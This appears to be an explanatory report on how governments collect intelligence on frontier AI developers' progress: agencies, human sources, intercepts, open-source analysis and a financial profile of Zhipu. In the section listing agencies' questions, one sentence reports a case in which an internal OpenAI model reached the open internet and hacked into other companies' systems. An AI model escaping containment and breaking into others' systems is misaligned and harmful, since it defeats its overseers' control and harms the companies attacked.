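# Government intelligence collection on the progress of frontier AI developers

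## What agencies want to know about an AI developer, and who collects it

Governments collect intelligence on frontier AI developers to find out how far they have progressed. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. All of them release some models and keep others internal, which means the developer has trained the model and may already be using it for its own work, but has not released it. Governments are most interested in internal models, since anyone with an account can test a released one.

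An official deciding which chips may go to China would want to know how Chinese companies used the last batch. A cyber defense agency would want some warning before a foreign company acquires a model that can break into power grids. Oliver Guest, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argued more generally in July 2025 that earlier warning of foreign advances helps American leaders plan their response.

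### The questions

No agency has published its list of questions about an AI developer, but one can infer most of it from what outside experts complain they don't know. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, described what companies know and policymakers don't about automated AI research, in which AI systems design, run and interpret the experiments that produce better AI systems. IFP was writing mainly about American companies, but an agency studying a Chinese company would want mostly the same information, plus a few other things.

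- What can its best internal model do? The answer would be a set of test results, and above all the gap between those results and the scores of the models on sale.
- How much computing power does it have, and how does it divide that power between training new models, running experiments and serving customers?
- Which methods does it use? A good deal of recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. IFP observes that people outside the companies still understand poorly how far more of this training improves a model.
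- How much of its research does AI now do? Useful signs include the number of human researchers, how often a person reviews the AI's work, and the share of computing power that goes to experiments an AI designed.
- How good is its security? This covers theft by outsiders and also escape from within. IFP cites a recent case in which OpenAI failed to stop an internal model from reaching the open internet and hacking into other companies' systems.
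- What does it plan? An agency would want the size and date of the next training run, and some idea of whether the company would share the result with its government.

### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence officers have long divided what they do not know into secrets and mysteries. Nye (1996), in *Testimony of Joseph Nye*, explained the difference to a commission on the future of the American agencies. Nye was a Harvard political scientist who had chaired the National Intelligence Council, which writes the US government's longer-range estimates. A secret is something one can steal, such as the size of the warhead on a Soviet SS-20 missile. A mystery is a question that even the people one would steal from cannot answer. Nye's example was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power a year later.

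An internal model's score on last week's test of hacking skill is a secret that the company has on file, and an agency could get it by recruiting an employee or intercepting a message. The next model's capabilities are a mystery, because even the company can find out what they are only by training it.

Nobody knows how fast automated research will speed up progress either, so an agency that copied every forecast in OpenAI's and Anthropic's files would obtain only guesses. Insiders themselves disagree. According to IFP, Anthropic's measurements suggested that capabilities had begun to improve faster with its Mythos models, while the independent research group Epoch AI had found no speed-up as of August 2026. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will do all AI research by 2028. A simple forecast by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, has AI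 doing over 99% of the tasks by 2032.

A developer's plans can include both secrets, which an agency could discover, and mysteries, which it could not. Geopolitic.ro (2024) quotes the Butler Review, the 2004 British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, on the "inability to transform a mystery into a secret". Lord Butler considered an enemy's intentions knowable, but not what a leader truly believes. By that standard, the approved budget for a data center is a secret. Whether a chief executive would really hold back a dangerous model while a rival was catching up is a mystery, and the chief executive may not know either.

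Some facts about a model fit neither heading. For example, a trained model may have an ability that no one at the company knows about because nobody has tested for it. An agency with its own copy of the model could in principle discover that ability before the developer did.

Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, prefers the word "puzzle" to "secret". In *Risks and Riddles*, published in Smithsonian magazine, he argues that an analyst can only frame a mystery, by identifying the important factors and judging how they have interacted before. For AI, those factors would include computing power, data, money and better algorithms. Treverton also warns against confusing puzzles with mysteries. American agencies treated Iraq's weapons as a puzzle with a technical answer and got it wrong, when they might have asked whether Saddam Hussein had reasons to boast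 of weapons he did not have. AI companies also have reasons to boast about their progress when seeking investors, or to keep quiet about it if they fear export controls.

### From tasking to warning

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* divides intelligence work into six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. An agency might, for example, want to know whether a Chinese developer has an internal model that finds software flaws better than any it has released.

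Planning comes first. The president, the National Security Council and the main departments decide that the question matters, and officials inside the agencies turn it into requirements, instructions about what to find out. These requirements guide what officers collect, so if none covers AI laboratories, officers may not think to question a source who used to work in one.

Agencies can combine several collection methods. Human intelligence is information from people, whether recruited secretly or interviewed with their consent. Signals intelligence comes from intercepting communications or entering computer systems. Satellites can photograph a data center. Open-source intelligence comes from material that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as research papers, job advertisements, company filings and released models. Nye compared the stolen items to a few fine pieces of a jigsaw and the open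 sources to the picture on the box. The proportions vary with the subject. Nye thought the useful material might be 90% clandestine on North Korea and 90% open on economic questions. Nobody has published a figure for AI. Open sources presumably provide most of the useful material on a developer that publishes papers and gives away its models, and would provide a smaller share if it stopped.

Agencies process the material they collect by translating it, decoding it or adding context to a source's report. Analysts weigh the results against their other information, write a judgment, and note the gaps, which become new collection requirements. The finished product goes to policymakers through the President's Daily Brief and other channels, and their reactions inform the evaluation.

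Warning is analysis of what may be about to happen. Its most disciplined form is indications and warning, in which analysts decide in advance which observable signs would show that a feared event is near, then watch for them. IFP wants the American agencies to do this for Chinese AI development. But even a good warning has to reach someone with time to read it. As an assistant secretary of defense, Nye started the day with a two-page summary of the overnight intelligence and often struggled to find five minutes for it. A report that a foreign laboratory had changed its training method would have to share those five minutes with other news, and someone in the room would need to be able to explain why it mattered.

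### Who does the work

The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the 18 members of the US intelligence community. According to Defense One (2026), the CIA mainly collects human intelligence overseas, with officers recruiting and managing foreign sources, often under cover. The Record reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe also raised the standing of the agency's hackers by making the Center for Cyber Intelligence a mission center in its own right. The NSA produces signals intelligence and helps protect American systems from other countries' signals intelligence. The FBI works mainly inside the United States, where it leads counterintelligence, which means detecting and stopping foreign spies.

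These agencies watch foreign developers and also protect American ones. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned about Chinese distillation, Kelley reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Distillation is the training of one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities.

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. It is not an intelligence agency, but it has a regular working relationship with the developers, which intelligence agencies often lack. That relationship matters most for American companies, because the law counts them as US persons and restricts how the CIA and NSA can spy on them.

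In Britain, GCHQ handles signals intelligence and cyber defense, and the AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, tests advanced models and studies their risks. China's Ministry of State Security handles both foreign espionage and domestic counterintelligence, roughly the jobs of the CIA and the FBI combined.

### Why a software company is an unusual target

Much of this intelligence apparatus developed around weapons. According to Treverton, the main Cold War questions were how many missiles the Soviet Union had, where they were, and how far and how accurately they could fly. The United States spent billions of dollars on satellites and other systems to answer such questions. Analysts could study nuclear programs in a similar way. Nye described how they could ask whether a country had certain facilities and how long the missing ones would take to build, and then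 estimate, for example, that an Iranian bomb was ten years away.

Analysts can photograph a data center, but the images show little beyond its capacity. The same chips can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and only the company's records show which they are doing.

A finished model is also a file that can be copied. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, so a thief who copies them gets the abilities without building anything. Nye described a similar problem in 1996, when he wrote that the ten-year estimate for Iran would no longer hold if nuclear material and experts arrived from the former Soviet Union through the black market. An estimate of a Chinese developer's abilities based on its chips would likewise be too low if the developer had stolen or distilled a better model from someone else.

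Agencies also have difficulty getting the expertise they need. American analysts studying a Soviet warhead could consult the government's own warhead designers, but the people best able to judge a rival's AI methods mostly work for private companies. The US National Academies note that the private sector now leads the government in many technologies, and that the government's access to them is often no better than an ordinary customer's or an adversary's. IFP therefore wants the agencies to hire commercial AI specialists under contract.

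An agency must also work out which company to watch. DeepSeek was obscure to most of Washington until its models caused a shock there in January 2025, although Guest points out that some open sources had been noting its importance for months. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise* argues that government policy offers a place to start looking for such a firm in China's huge technology industry. DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, runs China's largest program of computing vouchers, worth up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year to companies that develop models. That would have narrowed the search, though it would still have left many companies in the city to check.

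Spying on private firms is also politically awkward, and American officials have usually avoided discussing it. But in September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that information held by Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology can count as intelligence for the CIA, according to *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China to* (2026). This is a commentary in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in publicizing the remark.

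### The orders to watch AI progress

On October 24, 2024, President Biden signed NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It gave the National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to review the President's Intelligence Priorities and the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, the documents that rank what the agencies should collect.

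According to the public text, the review was meant to improve "identification and assessment of foreign intelligence threats" to American AI and the industries that supply it, including chipmaking. This meant looking harder for people spying on American developers, rather than tracking foreign laboratories. A classified annex dealt with adversaries' use of AI and may have gone further. The review's deadline was January 22, 2025, two days after Donald Trump took office, and its outcome is not public.

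The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 is much more direct. AGORA's archive copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), includes a recommendation to "Prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may have implications for national security. The recommendation appears, a little oddly, under the heading "Enable AI Adoption". It calls for collaboration between the intelligence community, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office, but it puts nobody in charge and sets no deadline. The item just before it puts the Defense Department in charge of comparing how quickly rival militaries adopt AI. Jenny Marron of IAPS noted at the time that the first three executive orders to accompany the plan all concerned promoting American AI, and wondered whether the security parts would get their own orders.

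The binding instruction dates from June 5, 2026, when Trump rescinded NSM-25 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum says the Director of National Intelligence "shall prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies". It is broader than the Action Plan's clause, since it covers chips, applications and foreign AI policy as well as frontier models. The 2024 review order is no longer in force. The Action Plan's clause was only a recommendation, but nobody has withdrawn it, and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page was still online in August 2026. Three days before issuing the memorandum, Trump also signed Executive Order 14409, on voluntary testing of American models' cyber capabilities, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

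How much collection has followed is hard to judge from outside. In 2026, IFP was still urging the CIA, NSA and FBI to dedicate resources to Chinese regulators, laboratory executives and company computer systems, and to bring their officers working on the subject into a single joint organization. IFP's staff may not know how much of this the agencies already do. The few public numbers come from the CIA. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), an account of remarks by Ellis, the agency doubled its foreign intelligence reporting on technology in 2025 and tripled its open-source reporting on emerging technology. Neither figure has a stated baseline, and technology includes much besides AI.

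## Human sources and intercepted communications

There is no detailed public account of an American operation against a named Chinese AI developer, whether through a recruited employee or access to the company's computers. The public record consists of recruitment videos, officials' speeches, an older NSA operation against the telecoms company Huawei, and Chinese complaints. The following description of how these methods would work on an AI developer is mostly inferred from how they work elsewhere.

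### What an insider can report

A senior researcher or executive knows things that the company may never write down. That person could report that the last big training run failed and whether the team blames the chips or the data, that two of the best researchers are about to leave, or that the chief executive has promised officials a release date that no one at the company thinks is realistic. An intelligence officer can also ask a source follow-up questions, which is impossible with a stolen document.

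Most employees see only a small part of the company. An engineer who keeps the chips running may know that a large training run began in March but not how the model scored. Even an honest engineer's account of other teams' work is hearsay from lunch or a staff meeting. Reports may also arrive late, since a source in China may have few safe chances to send one. IFP estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind the American frontier, so a report that took three months to arrive would have lost much of its value.

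Some sources make things up. An Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, fabricated reports of mobile biological weapons laboratories that became part of the American case for war in 2003. The CIA relied on German accounts of his interviews, and its own officers did not question him until 2004. A source in an AI company would have similar reasons to lie, because alarming news could bring more money or a quicker escape abroad. Few case officers know enough about training methods to catch such a lie.

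### What intercepts and intrusions can yield

An agency with access to a developer's computers could read the internal model's scores in the test database and learn from researchers' notes which methods had worked. The job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to tasks, would show how much computing power went to training and how much to serving customers. A chip inventory would help export control officials find out whether banned chips had arrived. Emails with a ministry might contain instructions to switch to Chinese chips or to delay a release.

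Intercepted records do not depend on anyone's memory, but they can be hard to interpret. A score of 83 on a test known only by an in-house nickname means little until analysts find out what the test contains. Interception can also miss key information, since executives may settle the most important questions in person and a careful company may keep its best results on a network with no internet connection.

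A company that suspects an intrusion can plant false data for the intruder to find. IFP wants American agencies to help American developers "track and mislead" industrial spies, and a Chinese developer could do the same with help from the Ministry of State Security.

### The CIA's appeals in Mandarin

The CIA began its public campaign in autumn 2024 by posting instructions in Mandarin, Korean and Farsi on how to contact it safely, according to The Tribune's *CIA releases videos in Mandarin to encourage Chinese officials to spill secrets*. The agency released two videos aimed at Chinese officials on May 1, 2025. In one, a party member watches the power struggles around him, fears for his family and contacts the CIA on his phone. A video in February 2026 told a similar story about an army officer.

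The CIA also wants scientists, though neither hero is one. The appeal that went with the February video also addressed people in science and advanced technology, according to Al Jazeera's *New CIA recruitment video targets Chinese military personnel*. An appeal on X a month earlier asked for people who knew about advanced technology, according to IBTimes UK's *Did The CIA Just Launch Mandarin Recruitment Drive On X?* AI researchers would fit both descriptions, though neither appeal seems to have been written mainly for them.

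Outsiders cannot tell how well the videos work. A CIA official told CBS News that earlier ones had "inspired new sources" but gave no figures (*CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers*). The official added, "If the videos didn't work, we wouldn't be releasing more videos." That is weak evidence that they attract sources, since the agency might also keep releasing them because they make Chinese security officers suspicious of their colleagues. The Washington Times (2026) reported in March that the videos had passed 100 million views on YouTube, by an outside critic's tally, and that two new ones accounted for 82 million. But China blocks YouTube, so many of the viewers were probably outside China.

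There are reasons to doubt that the CIA's recruitment videos will work. Global Voices' *The CIA is trying to recruit Chinese spies for the US government* (2025) found that many Chinese people were unmoved by the first videos, even though the anxieties in them were familiar. A television report, transcribed by GoTranscript as *CIA's Mandarin Recruitment Video Targets Chinese Officers*, cites analysts who think the CIA is still recovering from the loss of its Chinese informant network, which Beijing began to destroy in 2010.

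Surveillance has made recruitment harder since then. CIA deputy director Michael Ellis told Axios, in *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025), that Cold War methods of handling sources were getting much harder to use, partly because of adversaries' surveillance technology. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, says foreign services have also learned how American collection works. It says China is building digital infrastructure around the world, so American officers will more often work on networks that Beijing can monitor.

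Officers would rather meet a source outside China, but the Wall Street Journal and The Information reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers not to visit the United States and that some DeepSeek staff could no longer use their passports. China's 2023 Counter-Espionage Law widened the range of documents and data that count as espionage targets, which gives AI researchers good reason to be careful about what they tell foreigners. The Cipher Brief overstates the law's reach when it writes that the law made almost all international contact illegal.

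In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) ranked emerging technologies alongside China as the CIA's top priority and said that more officers would have to become as comfortable with code as with human sources. The speech does not establish whether the CIA has a source in any Chinese AI company.

### Huawei, and what China alleges

The best-documented American intrusion into a Chinese technology company is the NSA's operation against Huawei, code-named Shotgiant. The New York Times and Der Spiegel described it in March 2014, using documents that the contractor Edward Snowden had taken from the agency. The NSA got into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, read executives' emails and copied source code. It wanted to know whether Huawei had ties to the Chinese military, and to learn enough about the company's equipment to spy on the countries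 that bought it. According to Der Spiegel, the NSA complained in one document that it had more data than it knew what to do with.

The operation shows that the NSA was willing and able to infiltrate a private Chinese company and stay there. It is an imperfect precedent for AI, because Huawei's equipment carried other people's calls, which gave access to many targets besides Huawei. An AI developer would be worth infiltrating mainly for its own secrets. A modern developer would probably produce even more material than Huawei did, since its AI agents write logs continuously.

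In 2023 China's Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had been accessing Huawei's servers since 2009, largely repeating what the Snowden documents had shown. In December 2024 China's national computer emergency center accused an American intelligence agency of stealing trade secrets from a materials research institute and from a large company working on smart energy and digital information. The center did not name either victim or describe either as an AI developer.

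In September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry, 商务部 (2026), responded to Ellis's remarks about treating AI companies as intelligence targets by accusing American agencies of large-scale cyber theft around the world. A spokesperson said that Ellis had exposed "the bandit logic of hegemony in broad daylight", as translated in Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). The statement did not name any AI company as a victim and gave no technical evidence. Ellis's own statement that the United States was spying more broadly on China is better evidence of such spying than anything in the ministry's reply.

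### Spying on companies and spying for them

In its reply, the ministry also accused the United States of ignoring its own rule on commercial spying. In 2014 President Obama barred the agencies from collecting foreign companies' commercial secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, and an executive order repeated the limit in 2022. The rule restricts the purpose of the spying, so an agency may copy a Chinese developer's test scores to warn the president, but not its training methods to help OpenAI compete.

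American officials sometimes speak as if the distinction mattered less. After interviewing Ellis in 2025, Axios summarized the CIA's top priority as China, and in particular helping American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage". That help could mean better advice on export controls, which the rule allows, or passing on secrets, which it forbids.

David Cohen, a deputy director of the CIA under Obama and Biden, wants to lift the ban. He argued in Foreign Affairs in October 2026 that the United States puts itself at a disadvantage by refusing to do what other countries do. His proposal would cover only adversaries such as China and Russia, and the government would share the results only in designated frontier technologies. The source is 观察者网's *CIA前高官直说了：咱们要明着偷中国技术* (2026), a Shanghai news site's retelling of a South China Morning Post story. In the same story, Peter Chase, a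 former American diplomat, replied that choosing which companies got the secrets would invite corruption, and asked who would still apply for patents in a country known for stealing technology and handing it to other firms. As of late October 2026, the Trump administration had not revoked the ban.

### A joint organization for Chinese technology

In August 2026, IFP proposed a joint NSA, CIA and FBI organization to warn the government. The proposal would not require lifting the ban. The organization's staff would share a location, leadership and computer systems. Its targets would include regulators, executives, research leads, chip companies, the laboratories' own computers and the IT service companies that work for the laboratories. The service companies are included because hackers often break into one provider to reach thousands of its customers, as IFP notes elsewhere in its report.

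The case for a shared office is that each kind of collection can help the others. An intercepted message may reveal that a research lead is angry about a lost promotion, which gives a CIA officer a reason to approach that person. A source may know which server holds the test results, which saves the NSA months of searching. While investigating Chinese spies in the United States, the FBI may learn what they have orders to steal, and therefore what their sponsors lack.

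IFP would also give technology analysts across these agencies, and in military and satellite intelligence, access to all the raw messages and source reports from Chinese technology targets. Summaries can omit important details. For example, someone without AI training might leave out how much text a model was trained on, which a specialist could combine with the model's size to estimate how much computing power the training took. The outside specialists IFP wants the agencies to hire would look for such details.

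The analysts would then watch for signs that Chinese AI development was becoming dangerous, that companies were getting around chip controls, or that someone was breaking a commitment on managing risk. Under a separate recommendation, the agencies would find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of computing power and how they use it, much as they track nuclear material. IFP wants the White House to order the joint organization through a classified memorandum. SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Intelligence Community* had also proposed steering the agencies toward technology, using regular comparisons of American and foreign capabilities to guide what the CIA and NSA collect.

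The most serious objection is that more readers mean more possible leaks. The public knows about Shotgiant because a contractor with wide access copied the files, and IFP's plan would widen access and hire contractors. IFP would presumably reply that people cannot give warning based on material they are not allowed to read. The agencies could remove sources' names and log every search, but removing a name may not protect a source at a small company. If only four people attended the meeting that a report describes, the report nearly identifies the source. It would be safer to open most intercepts to the whole group and limit reports from the most exposed human sources to a few readers.

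Another problem is that many of the outside specialists would come from American AI companies and would still remember a Chinese competitor's useful methods after their contracts ended. Without strict rules on who may serve and where they may work next, the plan could give American companies the advantage that the 2014 rule forbids.

Spying can also damage diplomatic relations. Ellis's remarks alone raised tensions before a planned meeting of the two countries' leaders, according to CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026), and the discovery of a real intruder would probably do more damage. A company that finds foreign software in its training cluster cannot easily tell whether it was put there to copy results or to sabotage the next run. IFP wants the United States and China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress, and a spy scandal could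 end talks on them. IFP responds that someone must check whether each side is complying with an agreement, and it expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking until better technical methods exist.

The agencies also have other priorities. Ellis told Axios in 2025 that Russia, Iran and North Korea would remain collection targets and that drug cartels would get much more attention, even as staff cuts loomed. AFCEA's *CIA Deputy Director* reports that he warned in September 2026 that the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon still threatened American infrastructure. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has accused Chinese companies of helping Iran target American bases, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Hot competition’: NSA deputy sounds alarm on China threat, AI race*. However, MeriTalk reports that the CIA is bringing in its largest class of operations officers in 20 years, some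 of whom could work on technology. IFP asks for at least $84 million a year for CAISI but doesn't estimate the cost of the joint organization, so it is hard to say what the agencies would have to give up.

### An invented example

Suppose an engineer at Lantern, a fictional Chinese developer, tells a CIA officer that the company's new model "does most of the research". If true, this would be among the most important facts an agency could learn about a rival, but an analyst could not yet report it.

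The analyst first asks how the engineer knows. The engineer runs the chip cluster and heard the claim from the research director at a staff meeting, so the CIA has a secondhand account of a manager promoting the company's work. The analyst also asks for the original Chinese. The director said *yanfa*, "research and development", which covers a great deal of routine engineering.

The word "most" is also ambiguous, because AI research involves different kinds of work. IFP distinguishes software engineering, which includes writing the code for experiments, from research taste, or deciding which experiments are worth running. A model could do nearly all of the engineering while people still chose every experiment. Even a true and impressive result may be narrow. IFP cites a project in which Anthropic's models improved performance on an open AI safety problem by 97%, against 23% for two human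 researchers with a similar amount of time. An employee could honestly say that the AI beat the researchers, but the result comes from only one project.

Suppose that the NSA obtains a month of records from Lantern's job scheduler, and that AI agents launched 7,000 of the 10,000 experiments listed. That supports the director less than it seems to, because 6,500 of the 7,000 were small variations on experiments that people had designed. The agents devised only the other 500, or 5% of the total, and all 7,000 together used only 12% of the computing power spent on experiments.

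The analyst still has to check that the records are real, perhaps by comparing them with the data center's power use on the same days. If the NSA had instead found an email in which another manager repeated the director's claim, it would have added almost nothing, because both reports would have come from the same speech. The analyst should also consider the engineer's motives. If the engineer has just asked for help leaving China, the officer might test the engineer with some questions whose answers the CIA already knows.

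The analyst could then report that AI agents launched about 70% of Lantern's experiments that month, that nearly all of these were variations on human designs, and that the agency does not know how often people overruled the agents. The analyst would ask for the same records every month. If the share of experiments that the agents devised themselves rose from 5% to 30%, that would justify a warning to the White House.

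## Open-source analysis of foreign developers

An analyst can learn a good deal about a Chinese developer without a source inside it. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu publish technical papers and the weights of many of their models. Zhipu has also sold shares to the public, so it has to publish accounts. Little of this material concerns internal models, and some of it is months old when it is published.

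### Who does the work

The American government's main open-source office is the CIA's Open Source Enterprise. It grew out of the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, whose translations scholars could once read. Cheng (2020) complained in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency* that scholars could now read them only on government-approved computers. A War on the Rocks article proposes reopening the service to the public, perhaps through the Library of Congress. The office's work on AI developers is not public.

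Most published research comes from outside government. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, collects and translates Chinese documents in bulk. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, and Recorded Future, a company that sells threat intelligence, study many of the same subjects. Reuters reporters have searched Chinese records to check what officials and researchers say about these subjects.

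William Hannas, a former CIA officer now at CSET, told Congress in 2023 that American monitoring of foreign science was "frankly pathetic", according to The Washington Times (2023). CSET wants the government to set up a national center for this kind of analysis, so Hannas was not a neutral judge.

### Papers and released models

Chinese developers often release a model with a detailed technical report, which lets analysts follow a method from one company to another. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, drew on such reports in testimony to a House committee in April. A standard language model compares each word with every earlier word in the text, so the work grows roughly with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek developed sparse attention, which reduces this work by comparing each word with only some of the earlier ones, and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) adopted it. Moonshot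 reduced the work in a different way. Chan thinks Chinese companies care so much about efficiency because they have fewer advanced chips and less money than their American rivals.

A technical report usually comes out with the model or soon after, when the company may already be training the next one. It can also omit failed training runs or the use of a competitor's outputs for training, which a developer has little reason to disclose. Even accurate figures can be misread. In December 2024, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it for the cost of the whole project.

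Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, shows how widely developers use them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Such counts are nearly up to date, but anyone can inflate downloads with a script, and a model may be popular simply because it is cheap. The released files are more useful because an agency can run and test the model.

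### Interviews and job advertisements

Executives sometimes tell Chinese reporters things that take months to reach English readers. In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The newsletter ChinaTalk published an English translation that November, about two months before DeepSeek's models surprised policymakers in Washington. An analyst who read Chinese could have read the interview four months before the translation appeared. However, founders may complain about chips to lobby governments or boast about research to attract recruits.

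Job advertisements can reveal a company's plans before it has results to publish. If a company that has always used Nvidia chips starts hiring engineers who write software for Huawei's, it is probably preparing to switch. But a company may leave an advertisement up after filling the post, or try to mislead competitors by advertising for a project that does not exist. Employees' social media posts can also give early hints of events such as a departure or a delayed release. Employees can delete these posts within minutes, so analysts need to save copies.

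### Patents, registries and company accounts

China normally publishes a patent application 18 months after a company files it, which is a long time in AI. Companies can also keep their best training methods secret or file weak applications to impress investors. Patents may reveal more about a developer's users and imitators than about its own progress. In August 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patent applications and found that several institutions with military links had collected the outputs of American models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026).

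Company registries list shareholders, directors and subsidiaries. A new shareholder may be the first public sign of state investment, though the registered owner may be holding the shares for someone else. Commercial databases built on such records are a poor way to discover companies that nobody is watching yet. Arnold and colleagues (2021) at CSET used machine learning to search Chinese web pages for AI companies, and two good commercial databases did not label most of the companies they found as AI companies.

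The Chinese state publishes lists of registered AI services. *China's AI Landscape* describes a dataset built from them that records who is building what, where and when. The dataset separates companies that train or adapt a model from those that only run someone else's. Analysts can use the lists to find obscure developers, but the lists cover only services for the public, so a company could register a modest model and keep a much better one for its own researchers.

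Companies that list in Hong Kong have to publish a prospectus and then regular accounts. Zhipu and MiniMax listed one day apart in January 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. Moonshot and three other prominent startups had not listed by then. The accounts in Zhipu's prospectus ran only to June 2025, so they were six months old when trading began. The financial figures are still among the most reliable numbers in open sources, since a company risks legal penalties for falsifying them. A company's claims about its technology are closer to advertising. Zhipu, which is listed as Knowledge Atlas, wrote in its 2025 results of "firmly securing our place in the global top tier".

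### Military procurement notices

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises many of its smaller contracts online to attract commercial suppliers. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They found the requests using keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, and checked the Chinese originals of those they analyzed. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting. None was for a major weapons system.

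These notices appear before the purchase, so they are early evidence of what the military wants but weaker evidence of what it has. A unit may ask for a system that no supplier can deliver, or name DeepSeek because the company is popular. Award notices, which name the winners, come later and are firmer evidence. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found 2,857 AI-related awards over the same two years, shared among 1,560 organizations, only 338 of which had won more than once.

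Outside researchers' findings on DeepSeek can be compared with American officials' claims. In June 2025, an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that procurement records of the PLA and related organizations mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times, and that the company had provided technology services to military research institutions. Reuters, whose story ran in the Taipei Times (2025), could not verify the records. China's Defense Ministry called the accusation a "slander and smear", according to *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (Jiang, 2025) in the state newspaper China Daily.

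Four months later, in Jamestown's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) reported dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters found a dozen tenders naming DeepSeek and one naming Qwen but could not verify all of Jamestown's documents, according to a second Taipei Times story (2025). The military's procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, so several dozen are a tiny share.

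McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) added details from CSET's collection. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which American rules bar from export to China, for research using DeepSeek and Qwen models. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training system that would work with DeepSeek and could carry out "intelligent attack". McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot tell from their documents how much the PLA uses American chips.

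Outside analysts confirmed the official's earlier statement that the PLA wanted DeepSeek's models, but nobody has publicly reproduced the count of 150. The tenders do not prove that DeepSeek worked for the military, because a contractor can download its models without asking the company. The official may have had secret evidence of such work. Outside analysts had done better than officials at noticing DeepSeek before January 2025. A fuller comparison is impossible while most official judgments remain secret.

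### A profile of Zhipu

Zhipu, which began in Beijing in 2019, is unusually easy to study because it is a listed company. An analyst could have learned the following by the end of August 2026 from technical papers, sanctions records, research on the military and the company's accounts.

In June 2025 Zhipu employed 657 people in research and development. Its research spending grew 26-fold between 2022 and 2024, which it attributed to hiring and to buying more computing power from other companies. The figures below come from what Zhipu told investors, including its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

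| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Research and development (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57 | 84 |
| 2023 | 125 | 529 |
| 2024 | 312 | 2,195 |
| First half of 2025 | 191 | 1,595 |
| First half of 2026 | 954 | 2,131 |

In the first half of 2025, Zhipu used up about 327 million yuan in cash a month. That October it had 8.9 billion yuan in cash, short-term investments and bank credit, enough for about 27 months at the same rate. Its Hong Kong IPO then raised HK$4.3 billion (about $558 million), according to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster. Zhipu planned to spend about 70% of the proceeds on research, according to eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO*. An analyst could have concluded in January 2026 that Zhipu was unlikely to run out of money soon, unless its spending rose sharply.

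Over the next six months, Zhipu's revenue was five times what it had been a year earlier, but its research spending was only a third higher. Gross profit (revenue minus the direct costs of serving customers) fell from 50% of revenue to 26%. One possible reason is that Zhipu was selling more of its models through the cloud, which had earned it no gross profit in the first half of 2025. In that case, customers may have been using a larger share of its computing power. Price cuts could also explain the fall. Mo and Baptista (2026) report in *Zhipu AI first-half revenue grows 400%* that the company was introducing cheaper products.

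Zhipu's published models show some of its methods. GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, has 355 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). Outsiders could check its size because Zhipu made the model freely available. Chan's testimony shows that the company had adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention by April 2026.

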